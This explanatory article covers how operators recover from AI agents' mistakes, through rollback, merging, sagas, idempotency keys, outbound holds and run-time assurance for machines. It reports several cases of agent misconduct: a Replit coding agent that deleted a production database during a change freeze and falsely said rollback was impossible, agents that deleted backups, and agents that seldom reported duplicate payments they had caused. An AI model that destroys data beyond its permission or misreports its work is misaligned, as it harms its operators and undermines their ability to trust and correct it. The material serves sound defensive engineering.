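| In a different paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

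The merge does best, but it compares text, not meaning. Suppose the agent enters a wrong price and a colleague then updates the total further down the page. A merge will correct the price but keep the total based on the wrong one, so a person should still read the result.

Their Git experiment had a worse outcome. The agent made a commit, a colleague made another, and the researchers then ran the usual command for stepping back one commit. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake there, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard that checked the newest commit before the undo prevented this. Git's `revert` command is usually better for shared work because it reverses a commit that the user names and leaves later ones in the history.

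In the SQLite database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Tests of an undo should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

To undo changes to existing rows, Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional update. For invoice 4711, this would be "set the status back to pending if it is still paid". The update restored the row the agent had changed even when someone had since changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the condition failed and the newer value was kept.

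The condition can still be met when the undo would be wrong. If the vendor's invoice really is paid the next day and a colleague confirms the status as "paid", the value is still what the agent left, and the undo will wrongly set it back to pending. Checking a version number that increases with every write, even one that leaves the value unchanged, would prevent this.

All these experiments used small made-up files and databases, and the edits came one after another. They show how an undo can destroy later work but not how often this happens in practice. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when someone edits the file during the restoration.

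### Rewind, repair and replay

Merging is meant to preserve later work by comparing the results. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that instead logs users' requests. To undo a fault, the system first rewinds all its stored data to an earlier time. The operator then repairs the fault, and the system replays the logged requests on the repaired version.

Suppose an operator installs a faulty spam filter on Monday and finds out on Thursday that it has been destroying genuine mail. Restoring Monday's snapshot would remove the filter, but also three days of new messages. With replay, the operator rewinds to Monday, fixes the filter and runs the deliveries again, so the lost messages arrive. Replay also repeats what users have done since Monday, such as deleting messages or moving them to folders.

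Replay can change things that users have already seen. For example, someone may have answered a message that the repaired filter now removes. Brown and Patterson therefore track the visible inconsistencies and compensate for them. This takes some knowledge of the application, since a delay that is tolerable for an email may not be tolerable for a stock exchange order.

Brown and Patterson report a small performance overhead even on the hardware of the time, and one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. The system must log requests before they reach the service, so logging has to be in place before a mistake happens. To undo an agent's mistake, the operator would also need to separate the agent's requests from everyone else's and replay only the latter.

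### Keeping a record of what went wrong

Brown and Patterson's second step is easy to overlook when an agent does its own recovery. If a system restores both the files and the agent's context to an earlier point, the agent has the same information as before and may well repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues expected such repeats in most of the failed runs they studied.

AgentRewind deals with the problem by having the agent write a note before it rewinds. The note records what it tried, which assumptions proved false and what it might do instead. The system restores the files and the context, then adds the note to the context.

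In one test task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that continued from there created new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and it still hadn't completed the task after 26 restarts. AgentRewind restored the state from just before the catalogue program ran, which kept the repairs, and the agent reran the program with the right setting.

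Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, and then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the agent's context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than having no rewind. Without the note, the agent had no record of a failed approach and could try it again. When the files were not restored, the agent's context described earlier versions of them. Some of the drop may come from the test's rules, which ended a run after five submissions in a row failed at the same check. An agent with no record of its failures is likely to reach that limit sooner.

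The size of the gain also calls for some caution. Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, and after each submission the agent received feedback on which requirement it had failed. An agent in real use often gets no such feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

In another version, a safety model reviewed each action before it ran and rejected those it considered unsafe, with no rewinding. This version did much worse than plain continuation with GPT-5.4 and about the same with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The reviewer screened for unsafe actions, while most of the tasks called for correct engineering, so the result doesn't show that undoing actions is generally better than checking them first.

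Restoring an earlier state makes some of the agent's knowledge false, so the contents of the note matter too. An agent that picked up a key and then rewound no longer has the key, though it still knows where to find it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the note therefore includes facts about how the environment works, routes that succeeded earlier and the reason for the last failure, but omits any claim about the agent's current state. The system then picks the latest restore point at which the cause of the failure is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

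On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, an agent running DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without any recovery system. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, reflection alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%. The combined gain of almost nine percentage points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Yu and colleagues ran these tests in a simulation that can be restored perfectly, which is true of few workplaces.

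### When the undo fails

A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it, as happened at PocketOS. The usual defence is to keep at least one copy under a separate account whose credentials the agent never has. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents even an administrator from deleting a copy before a set date. This raises storage costs, since nobody can delete the locked copies early.

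An operator can also believe a backup is gone when it's intact. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

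If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or let the undo window pass. An agent's statement that recovery is impossible or has succeeded is a guess unless the agent has checked the storage system. The operator should look at the list of backups directly and, where possible, restore one to a separate copy before changing anything else.

Sometimes the backup really has failed, as with the Swedish competition show *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the show's finished second season (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, later investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 has an interest in the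 matter, but its finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim, so the case should not count as a known agent failure.

Recutting the season delayed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, reports a loss of hundreds of days of work. A test restore during editing might have revealed that the backup was broken before the finished episodes were lost.

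## Handling effects that have left the system

Rolling back an agent doesn't undo the emails and payments it has already sent. STRATUS avoided this problem by refusing any command without a matching undo, but an agent that pays bills and writes to customers can't work that way. Its operator can hold an effect back until it has passed a check, compensate for it afterwards, or make sure a retry doesn't repeat it. Holding it back is the first choice because there is nothing to repair if the check fails.

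### The output commit problem

Researchers met this problem long before AI agents, while working on crash recovery. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) starts with programs that exchange messages inside one system. Suppose the first program sends an order to the second, crashes, and restarts from a snapshot taken before it sent the order. The second program now holds an order that the first has no record of sending. The recovery system can fix the mismatch by rolling back the second program. That may force a third program back, and in the worst case every program returns to its starting point, which researchers call the domino effect. These rollbacks discard completed work, but they make the programs' records agree again.

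Rollback doesn't work on anything outside the system. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't take back the notes it has dispensed. The output commit problem is therefore to make sure, before releasing any output, that the system can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later.

Strom and Yemini's 1985 method, optimistic recovery, lets programs keep working while the log is still being written. In the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave the system only when every message that led to it is in permanent storage. For input, Elnozahy and colleagues recommend saving each message before the program processes it, because the sender may be unable to produce it again. For example, an agent that reads a web page, crashes and reads it again may find that the page has changed.

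These methods guarantee that a cash machine's records still show a withdrawal after a crash, but they don't help if the machine gave the money to the wrong person. An agent's operator has to deal with both crashes and the agent's own mistakes. To catch those mistakes, the operator has to hold the output until a person or a program has checked it, which can take far longer than writing a log to disk.

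*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) counts an effect as outside the system if anyone else can modify the place where it lands. A spreadsheet that colleagues can edit is therefore outside, even if the company owns it.

### Holding the effect until commit

Gmail's Undo Send is a familiar example of holding. After the user clicks "send", Gmail holds the message for up to 30 seconds, and the undo button works only because the message hasn't left yet. An operator can likewise hold an agent's messages and payments in an outgoing queue and choose how long to allow for undoing them.

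Holding a message for thirty seconds gives its writer time to catch a typo, but someone supervising an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day won't catch a bad one that fast. Reviewing queued payments once a day gives an accountant time to check them, but it can delay even correct payments by up to a day.

The email tool also has to report to the agent that its message is still in the queue. If the tool reports "sent" instead, the agent may tell a customer on the phone to check their inbox, and that statement is another effect nobody can take back.

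Holding an action back doesn't work when the agent needs its result to continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three parallel attempts to book the same trip with different itineraries. Only one booking should survive, but each attempt has to contact the travel companies to find out prices and availability. Some outside services offer their own holds, which let the agent get its answer without making a final commitment. A hotel may accept a reservation that lapses unless the guest confirms it, and card networks let a merchant reserve an amount on a card and collect it later.

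### Compensating with a saga

The standard way to organise compensation is the saga, which *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed to keep long database transactions from holding resources and delaying shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, each of which commits separately. The database guarantees that either all of them complete or it runs compensating transactions to amend the partial result. The drawback is that other users can see and act on the result of each step before the saga finishes.

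Sagas also suit work that crosses organisations, where no single database covers every step. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, describe a version for a service that runs multi-step programs. Their main example is a transfer between two banks, here with an amount of €500:

1. Debit €500 from the sender's account at Bank A.
2. Credit €500 to the recipient's account at Bank B.
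3. Email a confirmation to both people.

If step 2 fails, the money has already left Bank A, and the program cannot erase that debit from the bank's records, so it has to send a new €500 payment back to the sender. If step 3 fails and the developer wants to cancel everything, the saga debits Bank B and then credits Bank A.

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In this case it also protects the company. If the saga refunded the sender first and the recipient had already withdrawn the money, the company would be €500 short. When steps run in parallel, Cloudflare's system undoes them in the reverse of their starting order, because their finishing order can vary.

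A step that reports failure may still have taken effect. For example, a payment provider may charge a card and then lose the connection before it returns the charge number. Cloudflare's system therefore runs the compensation for the failed step too, and Kavitha and colleagues warn developers that the step's result may be missing.

Their own sample code shows how difficult this is. If the credit at Bank B returns no result, the sample's compensation reverses nothing, so if the bank did make the credit, the saga refunds the sender while the recipient keeps the money. The compensation at Bank A has the opposite fault. It pays €500 to the sender even if Bank A refused the original debit because the account was empty.

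*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) treats compensating for an action whose outcome is unknown as an error, even when the final balances happen to be right, because the program acted without evidence. Only the outside service can supply that evidence. It might offer a lasting confirmation, a way to look up a request's status, or a compensating operation that first determines what happened.

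#### When the compensation fails

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation has its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The recipient may have closed the account at Bank B, or the agent's access may have expired since the original payment.

Cloudflare's system retries a failing compensation as many times as the developer specified. If it still fails, the system records the failure and skips the remaining compensations. Skipping them is right in the bank example, because refunding the sender would cost the company €500 that it can't recover from the recipient. It can be wrong in an online shop, where a failed card refund would leave the goods reserved for a cancelled order, even though releasing them doesn't depend on the refund. In both cases a person has to resolve what remains, so the operator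 needs an alert and a record of which steps the saga has reversed.

Developers can avoid some of these failures by leaving the steps that are hardest to reverse until the end. The confirmation email is correctly placed last because it can't be unsent. If only the email fails, retrying it also makes more sense than reversing a transfer that both banks have completed.

Even a successful compensation can leave consequences behind. Suppose an agent orders the last machine in a supplier's warehouse and cancels an hour later. The supplier refunds the full price, but it has already turned away another buyer. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this phantom compensation. The lost sale can't appear in the agent's own records, because none of the agent's actions directly caused it and no compensation addresses it.

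Operators also need good records to find everything that needs compensating. If a vendor file contained the wrong bank details for a month, the operator has to find every payment that relied on them. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each external effect to the records that justified it, so that the operator can trace a bad record to a limited list of effects to repair.

### Making a retry harmless

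When an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. If the agent retries, it may pay twice, but if it gives up, the vendor may never receive the money.

An idempotency key removes this dilemma. The agent's software sends this identifier, for example "pay-invoice-4711", with the request, and the payment service stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without making another payment. A saga needs separate keys for each payment and its refund, as in Cloudflare's sample code, because the service might otherwise treat the refund as a repeat of the payment.

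The receiving service has to detect repeated requests. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* points out that saving the request on the agent's side can't make up for a service that keeps no record of repeats. Attaching idempotency keys to every call protects an operator only where the service checks them, and many services ignore them.

Without a key, an agent can check whether its first request took effect before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that leading models already do this, which solves the simplest form of the problem, while weaker models often retry without checking unless instructed to check. But if the first payment request is stuck in a queue, the agent will find no payment, send a second request, and pay twice when the first one gets through. Waiting longer before checking helps only if the maximum delay is known. When requests were delayed, only a key let the agents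 finish the task with exactly one payment or message. The agents also rarely reported the duplicates they had caused, so an operator has to look for them independently.

A cautious system counts money as spent while the outcome of a payment is unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies this rule to agents that share a budget. If an agent has €1,000 and a €600 payment gets no reply, the agent can commit only the remaining €400 until someone establishes what happened. This can delay legitimate purchases, but it prevents overspending when several replies are lost.

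### Combining the remedies in Atomix

Atomix is a program that sits between agents and their tools and applies all these remedies. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter that describes the effect of a call in two respects. One is whether the effect can wait. Atomix can buffer a local file write until commit, but a call to an outside service usually has to run immediately. The other is whether anyone can reverse it:

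| Effect | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file | Undo it if the work fails |
| Reversible at a cost | Buying a refundable ticket with a fee | Undo it and accept the cost |
| Irreversible | Sending an email or a bank transfer | Hold it for explicit release, such as a person's approval |

Atomix groups calls into transactions. If a transaction aborts, Atomix discards the buffered effects and compensates for the others in reverse order of dependency. It retries a failed compensation up to three times and then leaves it for the operator.

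When several agents work at once, Atomix also has to decide when a commit is safe. It gives each call an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of work. Each resource *r*, such as a file or a customer account, has a progress marker called a frontier, which records the latest epoch up to which all work on that resource is complete. A transaction with epoch *e* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it touches.

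Suppose one agent with epoch 5 and another with epoch 6 both change the same vendor file, whose frontier is at 4. The second agent finishes first but has to wait because the first is still working on the file. When the first agent finishes, the frontier moves to 5 and that agent's changes commit. The second agent is next. Agents that touch different resources don't delay each other.

The rule works only if the program that coordinates the agents advances each frontier at the right time. If the program advances a frontier too early, an earlier change can arrive after the commit. If an agent hangs, the frontier stops, and every later transaction on that resource is blocked until the program stops waiting for that agent.

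#### What the tests measured

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks: WebArena (browser tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and τ-bench (customer service). They made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded:

| Version | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Snapshot rollback with retry | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
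| Compensation without retry or frontiers | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper summarises this as 37–57% with Atomix and 0–7% without transactional retry. Most of the gap comes from retrying at all. With a 30% failure rate per call and no retries, an agent has a 2.8% chance of getting through ten calls without a fault (0.7¹⁰). In a simulated test, a version with retries and compensation but no frontiers completed 93% of tasks, compared with 90% for the full system. Frontiers therefore seem to add nothing to recovery from faults.

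Atomix and snapshot rollback performed almost equally on WebArena and OSWorld. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that frontiers explain Atomix's lead on τ-bench because its tasks are longer. That explanation is doubtful, since the tasks were largely sequential and the margins of error overlap slightly. The fault rate was also deliberately high, as the researchers put real rates at 1–10%.

Success rates also don't measure the main weakness of snapshots, which appeared in a separate test with emails. In 600 runs, each meant to send two emails, Atomix sent none before commit, while snapshot rollback let out 1,351, including 151 duplicates. The duplicates occurred because rollback restored the agent's state after a fault and the agent then sent the same emails again. Atomix without frontiers also sent no emails early, so holding the emails was enough.

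In tests where two to eight agents updated a shared counter, the final value was always correct with frontiers and always wrong without them. An ordinary lock that lets only one agent use the counter at a time might work equally well, but the tests did not include one. The prototype keeps its list of used idempotency keys in memory, so a crash erases the list and allows duplicates.

### How agents cope with a lost reply

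*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents recover when a request succeeds but the reply never arrives. Despite the benchmark's name, its experiments test recovery after faults, not sagas. They cover 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or alerting an engineer, in simulated business systems.

Each trial consisted of two runs with the same starting conditions. In one run everything worked, and in the other the service carried out a request but the agent received an error. This design separates agents that can't do the task from agents that can do it but can't recover. The main measure is the conditional recovery rate:

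*P*(success with the fault | success without it)

The main study ran two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in 2,880 pairs of runs (5,760 in total). Each pair had a normal run and one in which a reply was lost. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply in only 46.7%. When the recovery method was simply to retry, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

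Idempotency keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. On those three, recovery rose to 100%, including from 40% for subscription renewals and 65% for wire transfers. Three other services were safe to retry even without keys. Git, for example, will not create a release tag that already exists. All the remaining duplicates came from the other six services, where the key had no effect.

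Sah and colleagues then repeated the tests with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which did no better. They completed 79.2% of normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered from only 21.5% of lost replies. Keys raised this to 33.2%. When the researchers changed all 12 services to honour keys, recovery rose to 97.2% and duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an invalid response before calling any tool.

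This seems to conflict with the finding that leading models check before they retry. The difference probably arises because UndoBench prescribed the recovery method, and the simple version repeated a call after any error. The benchmark therefore measures the danger of automatic retries better than it measures a model's judgement.

#### Faults at different moments

The best response also depends on when the fault occurs. On four workflows with several stages, Sah and colleagues compared a fault before the service had changed anything, one partway through the change, and one after the change but before the reply. The figures are conditional recovery rates for the two commercial models:

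| Method | Before the change | Partway | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

A simple retry is fine if nothing has changed yet. If the service stopped partway, a retry always failed. Adding a key didn't help, because a key identifies one call and can't repair a half-finished sequence. Checking first let the agent finish only one of the four workflows, a software upgrade. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to direct users to it. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no way to remove it.

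The 75% for checking after the change probably overstates how well the method works. In a wider test on all 12 workflows, the checker could not see the result in seven. It did not retry in those cases, which counted as a success because every request in that test had gone through. In real use, some requests would fail, and not retrying a failed payment would leave the bill unpaid.

With only 12 workflows, the exact percentages could change a lot with a different selection of services. Keys had no statistically significant overall advantage in the main study, but they had a clear effect where services supported them.

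### Restored agents rewrite their requests

Idempotency keys work only if the retry carries the same key. Conventional software can usually send the same key because it runs the same code again. An agent restored from a snapshot writes its request again and may write it differently.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state could make it repeat a bank transfer. The experiment used the coding tool Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. In all ten trials in which the tool restored the agent to a point before the transfer, the agent generated a new reference and the bank paid again. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment is small and uses one model, but the researchers also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems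 in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an external effect would happen only once.

Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably fix this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. It is safer to have ordinary code create the key and store it where the restore can't erase it. Sah and colleagues calculated each key from the task, the tool and the arguments of the call. Their method survives a restart, but the key changes if the agent rewords the payment note from "Invoice 4711" to "Payment of invoice 4711". It also treats two intentional payments with identical arguments as one. A key based on the business purpose, such as the invoice number and the instalment, avoids both problems.

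Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call and keeping the log when the agent is rolled back. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the call would not run again. If it differed in substance, for example in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. They have not built this system, and the second model could make mistakes.

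The note that an agent keeps when it rewinds should also list the payments and messages it has already sent. Yu and colleagues' notes omit claims about the agent's current state, but a record of what the agent sent remains true after the restore.

### Reversals that institutions allow

Some effects that an agent can't reverse can be reversed by an institution that has rules for doing so. Stock exchanges, for example, can cancel completed trades. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges and the industry's regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall.

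The cancellations shifted losses from some traders to others. Someone who had bought shares for a cent lost a bargain. Someone who had also resold them at a normal price could be worse off, because the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, and they had to buy the shares again to deliver them. Investors who had sold at half price got no help, since a 50% drop was below the threshold for cancellation. The exchanges also chose the threshold after the event, so nobody trading during the crash could know which trades would stand. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approved more predictable rules later that year.

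On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders into the market over about 45 minutes. Under its narrow rules for cancelling trades, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only those in six of the roughly 150 affected stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30% from the opening. All the other trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Its shareholders bore much of the cost, because outside investors took most of the company in return for rescuing it.

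The exchange decided which trades to cancel based on their price, regardless of whether Knight had intended the orders. If an agent buys the wrong shares at the market price, its operator therefore can't expect the exchange to cancel the trade, even after reporting the mistake immediately.

Card payments are easier to reverse. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a payment and the card's issuer takes the money back through the merchant's bank. Card networks often allow about 120 days to file a dispute. Common grounds include fraud, undelivered goods and duplicate charges. The merchant can contest the claim, but if it loses, it forfeits the payment, usually pays a fee, and may not get the goods back. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, its bank may have to cover the loss.

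A chargeback is a poor general remedy for an agent's mistakes. If the owner authorised the agent to shop and it ordered the wrong printer, the merchant has done nothing wrong, and the owner usually has to rely on the merchant's returns policy. The same is true if the agent places an order twice, which is different from the merchant charging twice for one order. An operator who counts such payments as reversible may be relying on someone else to pay for the agent's errors.

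Bank transfers usually offer less protection than card payments because the recipient often has to agree to a refund. Paying invoice 4711 by card could make a mistake easier to correct, although the vendor may charge more to cover the fees and the risk of disputes.

### Disclosure

No institution can make a person forget what they have read. After a misdirected email, a recall request may remove the message from an inbox, but the sender can't tell from this whether someone has copied it. The recipient may promise to delete any copies, but the sender has to take their word for it.

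Some leaks can be compensated for effectively because the leaked information is valuable only while it works. If an agent posts a password in a public forum, the operator can change the password. This doesn't undo anything an outsider has already done with the old password, so the operator also has to check the access records. If the agent leaks a card number, the bank can issue a new card.

A medical diagnosis or a list of salaries can't be replaced this way. The company can warn the people affected and pay damages, but the information remains just as sensitive. A saga can complete its compensation successfully by sending an apology, but that doesn't make the information secret again. Idempotency keys don't help either, since they only prevent duplicates and one copy is enough to do the harm.

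Of the three remedies, therefore, only holding the message protects this kind of information, and only if the hold covers every route out of the system. An agent can disclose a salary list in an email, a shared document or the address of a web page it requests, and a queue for outgoing email would catch only the email.

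## Keeping a way back in physical systems

An operator can leave an email in a queue for a day and nothing changes, but a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 metres during a one-second check. It is also seldom possible to restore the earlier state afterwards. A driver can reverse a car to where it stood a minute ago, but the brakes have turned its energy of motion into heat, the tyres have worn slightly and the fuel is gone. A robot that cuts a plank in the wrong place can't rejoin the wood, and an injured person may never recover fully. Even when a machine can put everything back where it was, doing so takes time.

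Engineers try to make sure that the machine always has a safe manoeuvre available. It can move freely as long as it never enters a state it can't get out of.

### Recoverable states and the cost of a delay

A machine can be heading for an unavoidable crash before it has broken any safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. They call this an inevitable collision state. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying its safety rules indefinitely.

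For a car heading straight for a wall, the boundary of this set is easy to calculate. A car with speed *v* and maximum braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the brakes come on only after a delay *t*, the car first covers another *vt*, so its state is recoverable if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with braking of 6 m/s², the delay makes a large difference:

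| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 18.75 m | 41.25 m |

If the wall is 30 metres away, the car with the shorter delay stops with almost four metres to spare. The car with the longer delay hits the wall at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 12 m/s or less.

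Time spent checking therefore leaves less room to recover. A more accurate check that takes a second longer can make the car less safe, unless the car also drives more slowly or keeps a greater distance. Formulas for the safe gap between two cars extend the same calculation to include the possibility that the car in front also brakes.

The recoverable set also depends on which manoeuvres the machine can use. A car that can only brake has to treat some states as unrecoverable even though a swerve would have avoided a crash, so its checks produce more false blocks. Adding manoeuvres enlarges the set, but each new one needs verification too.

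### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a gate for machines that move. It lets a complex controller operate the machine for as long as a simple, trusted controller could still take over safely. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- The primary controller does the job well but is too complex to verify fully. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
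- The backup controller does something simple that keeps the machine safe, such as braking to a stop.
- The monitor watches for the edge of the recoverable set.
- The decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the brakes or motors.

For a car, one cycle might take a tenth of a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as accelerating gently.
2. The monitor predicts the state the car would be in at the end of the cycle if it obeyed.
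3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the car safely from that state.
4. If so, the decision logic releases the proposed command. If not, it sends the backup's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes this switching rule as a single equation. If *p* is the proposed command, *b* the backup's command, *x*′ the predicted state and *R* the recoverable set, then

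command sent = *p* if *x*′ ∈ *R*, and *b* otherwise.

A car that starts in a recoverable state will stay in one. The rule releases a proposed command only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the backup by definition keeps the car in a recoverable state. This is an induction like the one for STRATUS, but it depends on an accurate prediction and a working backup instead of a perfect undo.

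The main advantage is that nobody has to prove the primary controller safe. Engineers can replace or retrain it without verifying the monitor and the backup again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. A car whose primary controller constantly drives at the limit will keep braking hard, which is unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for the car behind.

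#### Choosing the backup and the switch

The backup must leave the system in a safe state. A car or a helicopter can stop, but an aeroplane that stops will fall, so its backup can circle over clear ground instead. A spacecraft's backup can enter an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

There are two ways to check whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can calculate the full set of recoverable states in advance, which makes the monitor's check fast but is often impossible for complicated machines. Or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state during every cycle. This copes better with changing surroundings, but errors in the model or the sensors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The simulation also tests only a finite number of points along the path, so it can miss a violation between them.

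Simulation also lets the system store the last manoeuvre that passed. If the planner fails to find a new one, the car follows the stored one to its end. Hobbs and colleagues note that even an unverified planner can then propose backup manoeuvres, because the monitor accepts only those it has checked. The car can also wait for a slow check to finish, but only until it has to start the stored manoeuvre.

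Designers also have to decide when the primary controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the state is safe again, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a decision by a human operator.

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It allows several monitors and backups to work side by side, such as one each for the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict when, for example, climbing to avoid a hill may take an aircraft into a no-fly zone. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first will climb anyway, while a single system that considers both might find a turn that avoids both. The combined system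 performs better but costs more to develop and verify.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the proposed command entirely, so a car that was cruising a moment ago may suddenly brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside the set the machine must stay in and negative outside it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the standard condition. For a machine whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, every state *x* in the set must satisfy

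sup over *u* of [∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which *h* changes. Its first term comes from the machine's existing motion and its second from the command. The function α limits how fast *h* may fall. It is zero at zero and increases from there, so *h* may fall quickly far from the boundary of the safe region but may not fall at all at the boundary. The condition requires that there is always at least one available command that keeps the rate within this limit.

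A safety filter then takes the primary controller's command and sends the closest command that respects the limit. If the machine starts inside the set and the filter always works in time, *h* never becomes negative, so the machine stays inside the set whatever the primary controller proposes.

Choosing *h* takes some care. For the car and the wall, the distance *d* alone won't do, because braking doesn't change the distance immediately and a fast car can be close to the wall before the filter reacts. The distance left over after an emergency stop works:

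*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

At 15 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, with no delay, *h* is 11.25 metres. If α(*h*) is 1 × *h* per second, the filter requires the car to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If α(*h*) is 0.5 × *h* per second, it requires at least 3.75 m/s². When *h* reaches zero, both versions require the full 6 m/s². A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, while a larger one lets the primary controller act without intervention for longer.

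The guarantee holds for the real car only as far as the mathematical model is accurate. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s². The filter still calculates that the car has 11.25 metres to spare, but the real figure is 1.9 metres, and the gentle braking it commands will soon use that up. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. An engineer can assume the worst plausible brakes, but then the filter will intervene needlessly on dry roads.

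### Automatic ground collision avoidance

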